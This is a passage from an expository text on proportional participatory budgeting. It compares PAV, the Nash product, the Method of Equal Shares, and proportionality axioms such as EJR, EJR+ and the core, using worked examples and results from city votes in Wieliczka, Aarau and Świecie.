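| PAV with k approvals per voter | 1 for each of the top k | 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | Usually the most proportional, and better with more places |

The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 don't ensure proportionality by themselves, since Harmonic Borda uses them and isn't proportional. The D'Hondt argument relies on voters giving no points to other groups' projects, but a Borda ballot gives points to every project except the last. A party whose projects many voters rank in the middle can therefore get a large score from people who don't support it.

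Two details limit what one can conclude from the table. Boratyn and Stolicki compare each rule with shares calculated from its own points, so k-Borda and PAV have different targets even when the rankings are the same. In their introduction, they mention that the Chamberlin–Courant rule has a bias towards small parties when there are few parties and many places, but in discussing their results they describe a growing concentration of seats under this rule.

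### Diminishing returns or priority for the worse off

There are two reasons to count a voter's second project at half the value of her first. She may have diminishing returns, so that a second playground is only half as useful to her as the first. Or the second may be just as useful to her, but the group gives priority to the worse off and would rather help someone who has none.

With approval ballots, the two reasons lead to the same formula, so one can't tell from the ballots or the result which applies. The reason does affect how to judge the result. If the residents of the town of 16 have diminishing returns at these rates, three a-projects and one b-project maximize total welfare. If every approved project is worth the same to them, this selection gives up 3 of the 32 possible approvals so that five more people get a project they approve.

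Peters and Skowron take the second view. They define a voter's welfare as the number of selected projects she approves, and they classify PAV as welfarist because it depends only on these numbers. PAV also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, a minimal requirement of equality. Suppose a change of committee lowers one voter's welfare from u to u − 1, raises another's from v to v + 1, where v is at most u − 2, and affects nobody else. The PAV score changes by 1/(v + 1) − 1/u, which is positive, so the more equal committee always scores higher.

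The two reasons lead to different rules when voters can give any value to a project. Suppose Ann values a library at 10 and a bench at 1, and the town selects both. With diminishing returns and PAV's weights, her utility is 10 + 1/2 × 1 = 10.5. With priority for the worse off, the town adds up her values to get 11 and gives less weight to her further gains as this total rises.

A common way to do this is to select the set with the highest **Nash product**, the product of all the voters' utilities. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used such a product in his theory of bargaining. Suppose the town has already chosen the library for Ann and a project that Ben values at 1. The last place could go to the bench, worth 1 to Ann, or to a flower bed, worth 0.9 to Ben.

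| | Bench for Ann | Flower bed for Ben | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 10 rises to 10.5, a gain of 0.5 | 1 rises to 1.45, a gain of 0.45 | Bench |
| Nash product | 10 rises to 11, which multiplies the product by 1.1 | 1 rises to 1.9, which multiplies it by 1.9 | Flower bed |

Weights for diminishing returns depend only on how many projects a voter already has, not on how much they are worth to her. A voter's total therefore depends on how the organisers divide up the list. With weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, one project worth 10 to a voter counts as 10, but ten projects worth 1 each count as 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9. The Nash product gives both cases the same value.

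The Nash product is nevertheless closely related to PAV. The set with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms of the voters' utilities. When a utility u increases by 1, its logarithm grows by about 1/u, much as a voter's PAV score grows by 1/(u + 1). Another advantage of the product over total welfare is that the winner stays the same if a voter multiplies all her values by 100, because this multiplies the product of every set by 100.

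Its drawback is that a single voter with no utility makes the whole product zero. In the town of 16, only the committee of a1, b1, c1 and d1 avoids this, so it wins. One remedy is to add 1 to each voter's utility before multiplying. Three a-projects and one b-project then have a product of 4^8 × 2^5 = 2,097,152, two a-projects and two b-projects have 3^13 = 1,594,323, and one project from each group has 2^16 = 65,536. PAV ranks these committees in the same order, but adding 1 makes the scale of a voter's values matter again.

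### Why PAV fails when costs differ

One can easily extend PAV to projects with different costs by choosing the affordable set with the highest score, but it then loses its proportionality. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) shows this with an example of two imaginary towns.

Onetown has 90,000 residents and $90,000 to spend. The 60,000 people in Leftside approve three projects that cost $20,000 each, and the 30,000 in Rightside approve one project, R, that costs more than $30,000 and at most $50,000. The town can afford all three Leftside projects, or two of them and R. Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives the first option 60,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 110,000 points and the second 60,000 × (1 + 1/2) + 30,000 = 120,000, so it funds R. But Leftside's proportional share of the budget, $60,000, would pay for all three of its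 projects, while Rightside's share of $30,000 would not pay for R.

Twotown is identical to Onetown except that every project costs $30,000. It can afford the same sets of projects, so PAV selects the same set. In Twotown this set is proportional, because each side gets exactly what its share of the money can buy.

PAV uses only the ballots and the list of affordable sets, which are the same in both towns. Any rule that uses only this information therefore gives the wrong result in one of them, whatever its weights. Peters and colleagues prove this for all rules that depend only on voters' utilities and the affordable sets, including the Nash product.

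PAV's failure can be much worse than in Onetown. Suppose 100 voters have $1 million, and 99 of them approve ten projects that cost $100,000 each. The last voter approves ten projects that cost $1,000 each, so her $10,000 share of the budget would cover all ten. PAV spends the whole budget on the 99 voters' projects and funds none of hers. Replacing one of their projects with all ten of hers would lose 99/10 = 9.9 points and gain only about 2.9. Peters and colleagues generalize this example to show that there is no limit to how far PAV can fall short of what a group's share could buy.

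A repair must therefore account for prices directly. The rule in Skowron (2026), *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, subtracts n/b points for every dollar that a set costs, where b is the budget. It replaces the PAV score with a related measure of how evenly voters could spread payments over the projects they value. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, designed this measure because the even payments implicit in PAV can make voters pay too much for a project.

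In the two towns, Skowron's measure equals the PAV score for the sets in the table, and each dollar costs one point.

| Town | Set | PAV score | Cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onetown | Three Leftside projects | 110,000 | $60,000 | 50,000 |
| Onetown | Two Leftside projects and R | 120,000 | More than $70,000 | Less than 50,000 |
| Twotown | Three Leftside projects | 110,000 | $90,000 | 20,000 |
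| Twotown | Two Leftside projects and R | 120,000 | $90,000 | 30,000 |

The rule selects the proportional set in both towns. Two Leftside projects without R tie with the winner in each town, but ties go to the more expensive set. In the example with 100 voters, the rule funds nine of the expensive projects and all ten of the cheap ones.

Skowron proves that the rule never exceeds the budget. If each voter's values lie between 0 and 1, the rule also guarantees that no group could use its share of the money to make every member better off by 1 or more. The proof does not give a fast way to find the winning set.

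## Giving every voter an equal share of the budget

Skowron's rule takes prices into account by penalizing a set of projects for every dollar it costs. A simpler way is to divide the budget equally among the voters. Many cities do a rough version of this by dividing the budget among districts and holding a separate vote in each. Peters and colleagues illustrate the reason with Circleville, an imaginary city of 400,000 residents with $400,000 to spend, where people vote only for projects in their own district. Northside, the largest district, has 120,000 people, so its projects get the most votes and the usual rule spends the whole budget on them.

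District budgets prevent this but create new problems. A project on the boundary must belong to one district, and people on the other side can't vote for it. Parents who want one large playground for the whole city can't combine their votes, and neither can cyclists who want a trail through several districts.

The Method of Equal Shares divides the budget equally among voters, who can pool their shares to pay for projects they want. Peters and Skowron introduced it as Rule X for approval ballots and equal costs. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, by Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, extended it to any costs and any additive utilities.

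### How the method works

The voters never handle real money. The organisers collect the ballots and then carry out these steps:

1. Give each of the n voters an equal part of the budget, b/n. Let b_i be the amount that voter i has left.
2. For each project p not yet selected, find the lowest price per unit of utility, ρ, at which the voters can cover its cost:

   Σ_i min(b_i, ρ × u_i(p)) = c(p).

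Each voter pays for a project in proportion to how much she values it, at a price of ρ per unit of value, but never more than she has left. If the people who value project p have less than its cost c(p) between them, no ρ can cover the cost. The rule selects the project with the lowest ρ, deducts the payments, and recalculates the prices for the remaining projects. It stops when no remaining project has supporters who can pay for it.

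Suppose the town of 16 voters has a budget of $2 million and each project costs $500,000. Every voter starts with $125,000. With approval utilities, a project's supporters all pay the same amount unless someone runs out of money, so the method starts with the projects with the lowest cost per supporter.

| Purchase | Supporters | Each pays | Each has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8 | $62,500 | $62,500 |
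| a2 | 8 | $62,500 | $0 |
| b1 | 5 | $100,000 | $25,000 |

The method then stops because none of the groups can pay for another project. The two c-voters have $250,000 in total, the five b-voters have $125,000 in total and the d-voter has $125,000.

In this run, no supporter has to pay less than the others. Skowron's *Computational Social Choice and Fair Participatory Budgeting* gives an example in which some supporters do. A hundred voters share a budget of $1,000, or $10 each, and there are eight projects that cost $200 each.

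| Number of voters | Projects they approve |
|---|---|
| 20 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 26 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 11 | D, G |
| 9 | C, D, F, G |
| 14 | A, F, G |
| 20 | H |

The method first buys D, for which 66 supporters pay $3.03 each, then A for $3.33 each and C for $3.64 each. The first two groups then have nothing left. Splitting G equally among its 34 supporters would require $5.88 each, but the nine who also paid for C and D have only $3.33 left. They pay that, and the other 25 cover the rest with all their remaining money, which is $6.97 each for 11 of them and $6.67 each for 14. Finally, the last 20 voters pay $10 each for H. Funding the five projects with the most votes, A, B, C, D and E, would have given the last 20 voters nothing.

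Under cost utilities, a project with v supporters costs each of them 1/v per unit of utility, as long as they all have enough money. The method then considers projects in order of their number of votes, as the usual rule does, but skips those whose supporters can't pay.

Equal Shares gives the proportional result in the examples where PAV does not. In Onetown, each resident has $1, so Leftside's 60,000 residents can buy their three projects at $20,000 each. In Twotown, where projects cost $30,000, they can buy only two, and Rightside buys R. In Phragmén's example, everyone helps pay for project x, which all 4,000 voters approve. The 3,000 voters in the majority then have enough money for three more projects, and the minority has enough for one, a project it would not get under PAV.

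### Spending what is left

The town of 16 has $500,000 left, exactly the price of a fourth project, but this money belongs to b-, c- and d-voters who do not share a project. In real elections, the Method of Equal Shares spends only 45% of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). Cities therefore combine it with a completion method.

The easiest way to spend the rest of the budget is by the usual rule, in order of votes. In the town of 16, this adds a3 or a4, which have eight supporters each, although those supporters have already spent all their money.

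A second completion method, Add1, raises every voter's starting amount by one unit of currency and runs the method again. It repeats this until the selected projects would exceed the budget, then keeps the last result within the budget. In the town of 16, the a-voters can afford a third project once everyone starts with $187,500. Add1 then selects a1, a2, a3 and b1, as PAV does. At $200,000 the b-voters could also afford b2, but five projects would exceed the budget.

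This agreement with PAV is expected when groups have no projects in common. A group of s voters can then pay for its jth project once each voter has j/s times the price of a project. As the starting amount rises, the groups therefore buy projects in descending order of s/j, the order in which the D'Hondt method allots seats.

Add1 can also leave money unspent, because the next increase may select an expensive project that pushes spending over the budget. For this reason, the developers' online calculator, *Method of Equal Shares* (2023), offers Add1 followed by the usual rule.

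### Extended justified representation

The method guarantees representation to groups of voters without anyone having to define the groups in advance. With approval ballots, a group S of voters is cohesive for a set T of projects if every member approves every project in T and the group's share of the budget, b × |S|/n, can pay for T. The guarantee, **extended justified representation** (EJR), requires that for every such group, at least one member approves at least |T| of the selected projects.

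In the town of 16, the a-voters' share pays for two projects, so EJR requires that at least one of them get two. The b-voters' share pays for one and a quarter projects, so at least one of them must get one. The c-voters and the d-voter can't afford a project, so EJR guarantees them nothing. Choosing four a-projects violates EJR because the b-voters get none, and choosing one project from each group violates it because each a-voter gets only one. The other three committees that seemed defensible all satisfy EJR, so it doesn't settle which group should get the fourth project.

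The guarantee protects only one member of a group because no rule can always protect all of them. Suppose six voters fill three places, so that any two voters can claim a project they both approve. One voter approves five projects, and each of the other five approves a different one of these. The first voter forms a cohesive pair with each of the others, so a rule that protected every member would have to select all five projects.

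EJR protects more people than its definition suggests, because it also applies to the smaller groups within a group. Any four of the eight a-voters can claim one project, so at most three of the eight could end up with no project they approve, even if their other approvals differed.

### Why Equal Shares satisfies it

The proof for approval ballots is short if all projects cost the same. Let each project cost 1, so each voter starts with k/n. Take a group S that can afford ℓ projects and whose members all approve the same ℓ projects, and suppose the method stops with every member approving at most ℓ − 1 selected projects.

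- Since the group can afford ℓ projects, each member starts with at least ℓ/|S|. If she never pays more than 1/|S| for a project, she spends at most (ℓ − 1)/|S| and has at least 1/|S| left.
- If this is true of every member, the group still has at least 1. At least one of its common projects is unselected, and the group can pay for it, so the method would not have stopped.
- Some member must therefore have paid more than 1/|S| for a project. But just before the first such payment, every member still had at least 1/|S|, so a common project was available for at most that price per supporter. The method always chooses the lowest price, so it would have bought that project instead.

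For general utilities, the group's claim to a project is the lowest value any member gives it, and its claim to T is the sum of its claims to the projects in T. Equal Shares satisfies this version only up to one project, meaning that some member's utility would exceed the group's claim to T if the city added one more project.

The town with a playground for $100,000 and a bench for $10,000 shows why. Suppose it has one voter, who values the playground at 9 and the bench at 1. The bench costs $10,000 per unit of utility and the playground about $11,100, so the method buys the bench and then can't afford the playground. The voter gets a utility of 1 instead of 9, although adding the playground would give her 10. With a single voter, exact EJR requires an optimal solution to the knapsack problem. Peters and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no rule can guarantee exact EJR and always run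 quickly, even when the numbers are large.

Both completion methods preserve these guarantees. Adding projects never lowers anyone's utility. Raising the starting amounts gives each group a larger share, so it can still afford any set of projects it could afford before.

### A version that one can check

*Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) points out that checking whether a result satisfies EJR is computationally hard, and that large groups that agree on many projects are rare in real votes. In 2023, Markus Brill and Jannik Peters proposed EJR+, a stronger version that avoids both problems. Under EJR+, a group large enough to claim ℓ projects no longer needs ℓ projects in common. If its members all approve even one unselected project, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ selected projects.

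Suppose eight of 16 voters agree on only one project, though their shares of the budget cover two of the four places. EJR guarantees that at least one of them approves a selected project. Under EJR+, if the town rejects their common project, at least one of them must approve at least two selected projects. One can check a committee by counting, for each rejected project and each number ℓ, the project's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ selected projects. The committee violates EJR+ if any of these groups is large enough to claim ℓ places.

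These definitions count approvals or the cost of approved projects. In October 2026, Skowron extended them to additive utilities by asking what a group could have paid for. Let W be the selected set, c a rejected project, and S a group whose members value c at u_S(c) in total. If they split its cost in proportion to their values, they pay c(c)/u_S(c) per unit of utility. Skowron's weak EJR+ up to one requires that at this rate at least one member i could not have paid for c as well as everything she got from W:

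c(c)/u_S(c) × (u_i(W) + u_i(c)) > b/n.

In the town of 16, the committee with one project from each group fails when c is a2. The eight a-voters would each pay $62,500 per project, so a1 and a2 together would cost each of them $125,000. Each of them has exactly that much, so they could have bought both.

Skowron's strong version uses a lower rate for any selected project that the group could have bought more cheaply. In his example, 1,000 voters fill 20 places from three lists of ten projects, A, B and C. Five hundred voters approve A and B, 499 approve only A, and one approves all three. Selecting A and C satisfies EJR+, and no group could do better with its own share, but ten places go to projects with a single supporter.

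The strong version rules this out. If the first 999 voters split the cost of the ten projects on list A, each pays about 1% of the price of one project. The 500 who also approve B would each pay another 0.2% to buy one of its projects. Each voter's share of the budget is 2% of the price of one project, so they could easily afford it. Equal Shares buys all of A and five projects from B.

Skowron proves that Equal Shares always satisfies the strong version up to one project, and that this version implies EJR up to one. The requirement is also quick to check. For each rejected project, the check starts with all the voters and repeatedly removes anyone whose payments would exceed her share. Removing people can only raise the payments of those who stay, so nobody removed could belong to a group with a valid complaint. If anyone who values the project remains once the removals stop, the result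 violates the requirement.

Equal Shares can fail a stronger condition called full justified representation. Suppose a group can afford three projects, and one third of its members approve the first and second, one third the second and third, and one third the first and third. The condition requires that at least one member get two projects they approve, even though no project has everyone's approval. Equal Shares does not guarantee this. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) presents a rule that runs quickly and meets the condition up to one project.

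### Three city elections

The developers' index of *Election Results* lists three cities that used the method in 2023.

| | Wieliczka, Poland | Aarau, Switzerland | Świecie, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | April | June | September |
| Budget | 1,000,000 zł | 50,000 francs | 1,070,000 zł |
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,800 | 2,553 |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
| Winning projects | 30 | 17 | 17 |
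| Ballot | Approve any number | Divide 10 points among at least three | Approve at least three |

Wieliczka was the first city to use the method, applying it to a budget for environmental projects. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* compares the result with what the usual rule would have selected from the same ballots.

| | Equal Shares | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Winning projects | 30 | 23 |
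| Voters with none of their projects funded | 18% | 28% |
| The same, among voters who approved at least two | 9% | 15% |
| Average number of funded projects per voter | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Greatest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The usual rule would have funded four projects, with 1,453 votes in total, that were not funded under Equal Shares. Under Equal Shares, that money went to 11 other projects, with 2,414 votes in total. The usual rule would also have left the southern part of the municipality without any projects.

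The fall in the number of voters who got none of the projects they voted for is the most persuasive of these figures. The average number of funded projects is less persuasive because it favours a rule that funds many cheap projects. The method's developers took part in the analysis, and the comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way under either rule.

Half of Wieliczka's voters approved only one project, which made it hard for the method to spend their money. Świecie responded by requiring each voter to approve at least three projects. It also excluded any project whose share of the voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. The second rule removed one project, which 14.7% of voters had voted for and which would have cost 48.2% of the budget.

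*Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that Equal Shares funded projects in every district of Aarau, and most of these projects were cheap. According to the city's own comparison, the usual rule would have funded only city-wide projects and projects in the central district.

### Evidence from past ballots

*Benefits of using the Method of Equal Shares* acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from applying the method to elections that used another rule. Peters and colleagues examined 366 elections in Polish cities and found that the official result violated EJR in at least 59, or 16%. In most of these cases, a group of voters had none of their approved projects funded, although their share of the budget could have paid for a rejected project they all approved.

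The researchers also compared Equal Shares with the cities' actual system, which holds one vote for each district and another for city-wide projects. A single vote with Equal Shares always distributed utility more evenly and usually raised the total. They measured utility both by counting approvals and by drawing a random value for each approved project around its cost, so the second set of results depends partly on invented preferences. The three completion methods they tested gave substantially different results, so a city's choice of completion method can decide which projects win.

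In *Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis*, Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) collected data from more than 650 elections, mostly Polish, in Pabulib, a public data library. They conclude that Equal Shares would have been considerably fairer than the usual rule, and find that cities using a proportional rule could often do without separate votes for districts or categories of project.

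### Objections

Equal Shares is harder to explain than a count of votes, but the voters' task doesn't change, and the calculation shows specifically why each losing project lost. In Wieliczka, an educational path costing 100,000 zł lost because its supporters had spent 62,700 zł on more popular projects and had only 93,900 zł left. Residents can repeat the calculation on their own computers.

Such explanations can also be awkward. A "green lesson" project costing 50,000 zł lost because its supporters had 49,998 zł. Paying the missing 2 zł would not have saved it, because the city had only 4,921 zł of real money left. The supporters had more than the city because Add1 had raised each voter's amount from 151 zł, an equal share of the actual budget, to 313 zł. Together, the voters had about 2.06 million zł, more than twice the actual budget, and spent less than half of it.

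Another objection is that the method funds fewer large projects. Before completion, a project that costs 30% of the budget can win only if at least 30% of voters support it and those supporters have enough of their shares left to fund it. Under the usual rule, it needs only to rank high enough to fit in the budget. The developers reply that large projects can still win with enough support. In Wieliczka, for example, a 100,000 zł project needed at least 320 votes, about 5% of voters, after Add1 had raised voters' shares. Whether a city should accept this limit depends on whether it sees the budget as belonging to individual voters or wants to build things that only a large minority would use.

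The result also depends heavily on how the organisers convert ballots into utilities. In a 2019 vote in the 16th arrondissement of Paris, a €560,000 sports facility received 775 votes, and a €3,000 school project to build a board game received 670. With approval utilities, the facility costs €723 per supporter and the game €4.48, so the game would come up far earlier under Equal Shares. With cost utilities, the facility comes first because it has more votes.

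With approval utilities, Equal Shares can reject a project that everyone wants. Peters and colleagues describe 100 voters with $200, a project B that costs $200 and that everyone approves, and a project C that costs $1 and has one supporter. They use the example to criticise Phragmén's rule, which pays voters their money gradually, but Equal Shares also fails. C costs its supporter $1 and B costs each of its supporters $2, so the method buys C first. The voters then have $199 left and can't buy B. Add1 doesn't help, because with one more cent each the voters would buy both projects and exceed the budget. Cost utilities avoid the problem, since B's price per unit of utility is 1/100 and C's is 1.

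Cities can rely less on such assumptions by asking voters for more information, as Aarau did with its ten points. Cities that use approval ballots have to choose one. *Proportionality in Approval-Based Participatory Budgeting* proves that no rule can provide guarantees based on EJR for both approval utilities and cost utilities at the same time. Equal Shares provides a weaker guarantee for both, which counts all the funded projects that at least one member of a group approves, instead of only those that any one member approves.

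## The core, where no group can do better with its own share

An outcome is in the core if no group of voters could use its share of the budget to make all its members better off. Extended justified representation protects voters who agree on the same projects, and full justified representation measures every member of a group against the same target. The core requires neither agreement nor a common target. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where an outcome is in the core if no group of players would do better on its own. In a city, a group's share of the budget serves only as a standard of comparison.

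### When a group blocks an outcome

Let W be the selected set. A group S blocks W if there is a set T of projects such that

cost(T) ≤ b × |S|/n, and u_i(T) > u_i(W) for every voter i in S.

The set T may include projects that are already in W, and members of S may like T for different reasons. W is in the core if no group blocks it. When all projects cost the same and the full budget covers k of them, the first condition becomes |S| ≥ |T| × n/k, so a group needs n/k voters, known as the Hare quota, for each project in T.

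Every member of S must gain. If it were enough for one member to gain while the others lost nothing, there would often be no stable outcome. Suppose four voters each approve a different project and only two can be chosen. Whichever two are chosen, the other two voters get nothing. Their combined share covers one project, so they could choose a project that one of them approves. That voter would gain and the other would be no worse off, so every committee would be blocked.

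To check whether a committee W is in the core, one can count the voters who would gain from each possible set T. Counting all of them is enough, because if any group can block with T, the group of everyone who gains can too. Fang (2026), in *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections*, notes that T blocks W exactly when k times this count is at least n times the number of projects in T. The difficulty is the number of sets to check, and Becker and colleagues note that deciding whether a committee is in the core is NP-hard.

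### Three committees in the town of 16

In the town of 16, a group needs four voters for each project it proposes. The two committees that violate extended justified representation are also outside the core. The five b-voters block the committee a1, a2, a3 and a4 by proposing b1, and the eight a-voters block the committee a1, b1, c1 and d1 by proposing a1 and a2.

No group blocks the selection of a1, a2, a3 and b1. An a-voter gains only if all four a-projects are funded, which takes all 16 voters, and the other eight would not gain. A b-voter gains only from two or more b-projects. Funding two takes eight voters, but only five would gain. Adding c1 would attract two more voters but raise the number required to 12. If a group funds no b-project, c1 and d1 have only three supporters between them.

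The committees {a1, a2, b1, b2} and {a1, a2, b1, c1} are also in the core, for similar reasons. When groups have no projects in common, the core only guarantees each group the number of projects that its share can buy, rounded down. Like extended justified representation, it therefore does not determine which project takes the fourth place.

### Numerical values can leave the core empty

If voters can give projects any values, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose a town has two districts with three voters each and can afford three projects that cost the same. Each district has three projects of its own, which the other district values at 0. The voters in each district value their own projects as follows:

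| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second voter | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third voter | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Only three projects can be chosen for the two districts, so one district gets at most one. If it gets x, its second and third voters prefer z. If it gets y, its first and third voters prefer x, and if it gets z, its first and second voters prefer y. Two of the six voters have a large enough share of the budget to fund one of the three projects, so in each case the pair blocks the outcome, and the core is empty.

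*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) uses the same kind of cycle in a smaller example with three voters and three projects. Each voter values the projects at 1, 0.5 and 0, in an order that rotates from voter to voter. Each project costs 2 and the budget is 3, so the group can fund only one. Whichever project wins, two voters both prefer the same other project, and their combined share of 2 pays for it. In the larger example, the second district makes the cycle possible when costs are equal.

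Such a cycle can't arise among three voters if every value is 0 or 1. The changes from x to z, from y to x and from z to y would each need two supporters, or six in total. But each voter supports at most one change, so there are at most three supporters in total. For example, a voter who approves only x supports only the change from y to x, and a voter who approves x and y supports only the change from z to y. This argument covers only the smallest case, but it suggests why researchers hoped that approval ballots would behave better.

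Approval ballots don't help if the organisers count projects by their cost. Suppose three villages with equal populations have $2.1 million, and each pair of villages wants a road between them for $1.1 million. Each village also wants two projects of its own, which cost $300,000 and $200,000. Under cost utilities, every outcome has a group that blocks it:

- If there is no road, each village gets at most $500,000 worth of projects. Two villages have a share of $1.4 million and could build their road, which would give each of them $1.1 million.
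- If there is a road between villages 1 and 2, village 3 gets at most $500,000. Villages 1 and 3 could instead build their own road and village 1's $300,000 project. Village 3 would gain, and so would village 1 unless it already has the $300,000 project. The same is true of village 2.
- If villages 1 and 2 have both the road and their $300,000 projects, $400,000 is left. That is too little for both of village 3's own projects, which it could buy with its $700,000 share.

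The budget can't pay for two roads. The costs come from *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* (2023), which uses them with a measure that splits each project's cost among its supporters. According to its full title, the core can be empty for nearly all measures based on cost.

### A core with scaled utilities

Fain and colleagues mainly study a different version of the core. A group that objects may spend the whole budget, but its members' utilities are multiplied by the group's share of the population. If half the voters have identical preferences, they should get at least half the utility they could get from the whole budget.

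This standard can be impossible to meet when a town must fund projects in full. In the town of 16, the d-voter could get one project from the whole budget, so her claim is 1/16 of a project. Only a committee with d1 meets it. Likewise, the c-voters need c1, and the b-voters need at least one of their projects. The only committee that gives every voter something is a1, b1, c1 and d1. It gives each a-voter one project, but their claim is two, half of the four they could get from the whole budget.

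Fain and colleagues therefore look for outcomes close to the core. They normalize each voter's values so that the highest is 1, add 1 to every utility, and select the committee with the highest Nash product. With equal costs, no group's scaled utilities can then exceed its actual ones by at least 2 for every member and by more than 2 for at least one. This limit is useful if voters get dozens of projects each, but every possible committee in the town of 16 satisfies it.

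### Ten years of partial answers

Whether the core always contains a committee for approval ballots and equal costs was an open question from 2016, which Peters and colleagues called the "most tantalizing open problem in this area". Some researchers proved approximate versions. Peters and Skowron showed in 2020 that PAV comes within a factor of 2 of the core in voters' utilities. Jiang and colleagues proved the same year that some committee is always safe from blocking if a blocking group must be 16 times as large as usual, and others reduced this factor to 3.651 in 2025 and to 2 in 2026. Exact results covered only limited cases. Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, proved that the core contains a committee when there are up to eight seats or up to 15 candidates. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee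 Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, proved the same for elections with at most seven different ballots. Fang's computer-assisted proof for nine seats appeared in September 2026, the same month as the general theorem.

The difficulty comes from having to fund projects in full. If a group can fund projects in part, a stable outcome always exists, and an obvious approach is to find one and round it to whole projects. The paper on voter types gives an example of how rounding can go wrong. Three projects can be funded, and six voters are divided into two trios. Within each trio, each pair of voters approves a different project, so there are six projects in all. Funding half of each project gives every voter one unit of utility. But any three whole projects include at least two from the same trio, and one voter approves both. The three projects have only six approvals between them, so at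 least one of the six voters gets nothing.

This does not make the core empty, because only one voter gets nothing and a project requires two. Becker and colleagues found that a stable committee exists in every such case with six voters. For seven voters, a computer search found 54,985 cases to deal with, and such a search quickly becomes infeasible as the number of voters grows.

### Payments that prove a committee stable

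In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that every election with approval ballots and equal costs has a committee in the core. GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session with the researchers.

The proof relies on imaginary payments, as the Method of Equal Shares does, but the voters do not have to spend everything. Let q be the quota n/k. The payments must meet four conditions:

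- **Budget:** Each voter has 1 unit of money. She divides it between payments to selected projects that she approves and a reserve that she keeps.
- **Reserve:** Her reserve is at least as large as her largest payment.
- **Rejected projects:** The supporters of each rejected project have less than q in their reserves in total.
- **Price cap:** Each selected project receives at most q in total.

In the town of 16, where q is 4, such payments exist for the committee a1, a2, a3 and b1. Each voter can divide her money equally between her selected projects and her reserve.

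| Group | Each voter pays | Each voter keeps | Total for each selected project | Total reserves behind each rejected project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (8 voters) | 1/4 to each of a1, a2, a3 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| b (5 voters) | 1/2 to b1 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| c (2 voters) | Nothing | 1 | None selected | 2 |
| d (1 voter) | Nothing | 1 | None selected | 1 |

No total in the last two columns reaches 4, so all four conditions hold. No payments can work for the committee a1, a2, a3 and a4, because the b-voters have nothing to pay for and so have 5 units in reserve, enough to buy b1. Payments also can't work for a committee with one project from each group. An a-voter can't pay more than half her money for a1, because her reserve must be at least as large as her payment. The eight a-voters therefore have at least 4 units in reserve, which exceeds the limit for a2.

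### Why these payments rule out a blocking group

Suppose payments meet the four conditions for a committee W, but a group S would prefer a set T. Let each member of S pay for the projects in T that she approves. She pays the same as before for each project that is also in W, and the amount of her reserve for each new one.

1. Each member approves more projects in T than in W. For every approved project in W that T leaves out, T therefore has a new one that she approves, and at least one further new one.
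2. A new project costs her as much as her reserve, which is at least as much as she paid for the project it replaces. The further new project costs her an amount equal to the reserve itself. Her charges therefore add up to at least her original 1 unit, and the group pays at least |S|.
3. Each project in T that was already in W receives at most q, by the price cap. Each new project receives less than q, by the condition on rejected projects. Since T has at least one new project, it receives less than q × |T| in total.
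4. It follows that |S| < q × |T|, so the group is too small to afford T.

The payments therefore work as a certificate. Checking a committee directly would involve every set T, but anyone can check the payments by adding them up. A linear program, which computers solve quickly, can find suitable payments for a given committee or show that there are none.

This works because the payments guarantee slightly more than the core requires. Becker and colleagues show that such payments exist exactly when a committee remains stable even if voters can join a group with part of their weight and the group can propose parts of projects. They call this stronger property core+, by analogy with EJR+.

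The payments also imply EJR+. Suppose a rejected project has a group of supporters large enough to claim ℓ places, and each of them approves at most ℓ − 1 selected projects. Each supporter's money is divided into at most ℓ parts, and the reserve is the largest, so she keeps at least 1/ℓ. The group has at least ℓq members, so together they keep at least q, which contradicts the condition on rejected projects.

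### What Equal Shares and PAV are missing

The Method of Equal Shares guarantees payments that meet the conditions on the budget, rejected projects and the price cap. But it lets voters spend all their money, as the a-voters do in the town of 16, so they may have none left to support a claim to a better set.

PAV guarantees everything except the price cap. To see this, let each voter divide her unit evenly, so that a voter with u approved projects in the committee pays 1/(u + 1) for each and keeps the same amount. If the committee gained another project that she approves, her PAV score would also rise by 1/(u + 1). Her reserve is therefore exactly what a new project would add to the score. The condition on rejected projects then follows from an argument about swaps:

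1. Suppose the supporters of a rejected project have at least n/k in reserve. Adding the project raises the PAV score by at least n/k, and the committee now has k + 1 projects.
2. Removing a project costs each supporter 1 divided by her current number of approved projects. If one adds up what she would lose from each possible removal, the total is 1, or 0 if she approves none. For all voters and all k + 1 projects, the total is at most n, so there is a project whose removal costs at most n/(k + 1).
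3. This is less than n/k, so the swap raises the PAV score. A committee with the highest PAV score can't have such a rejected project.

In the town of 16, the committee a1, b1, c1 and d1 has a PAV score of 16. Replacing d1 with a2 raises the score to 19, because adding a2 gains 4 and removing d1 loses 1.

### When PAV overcharges voters

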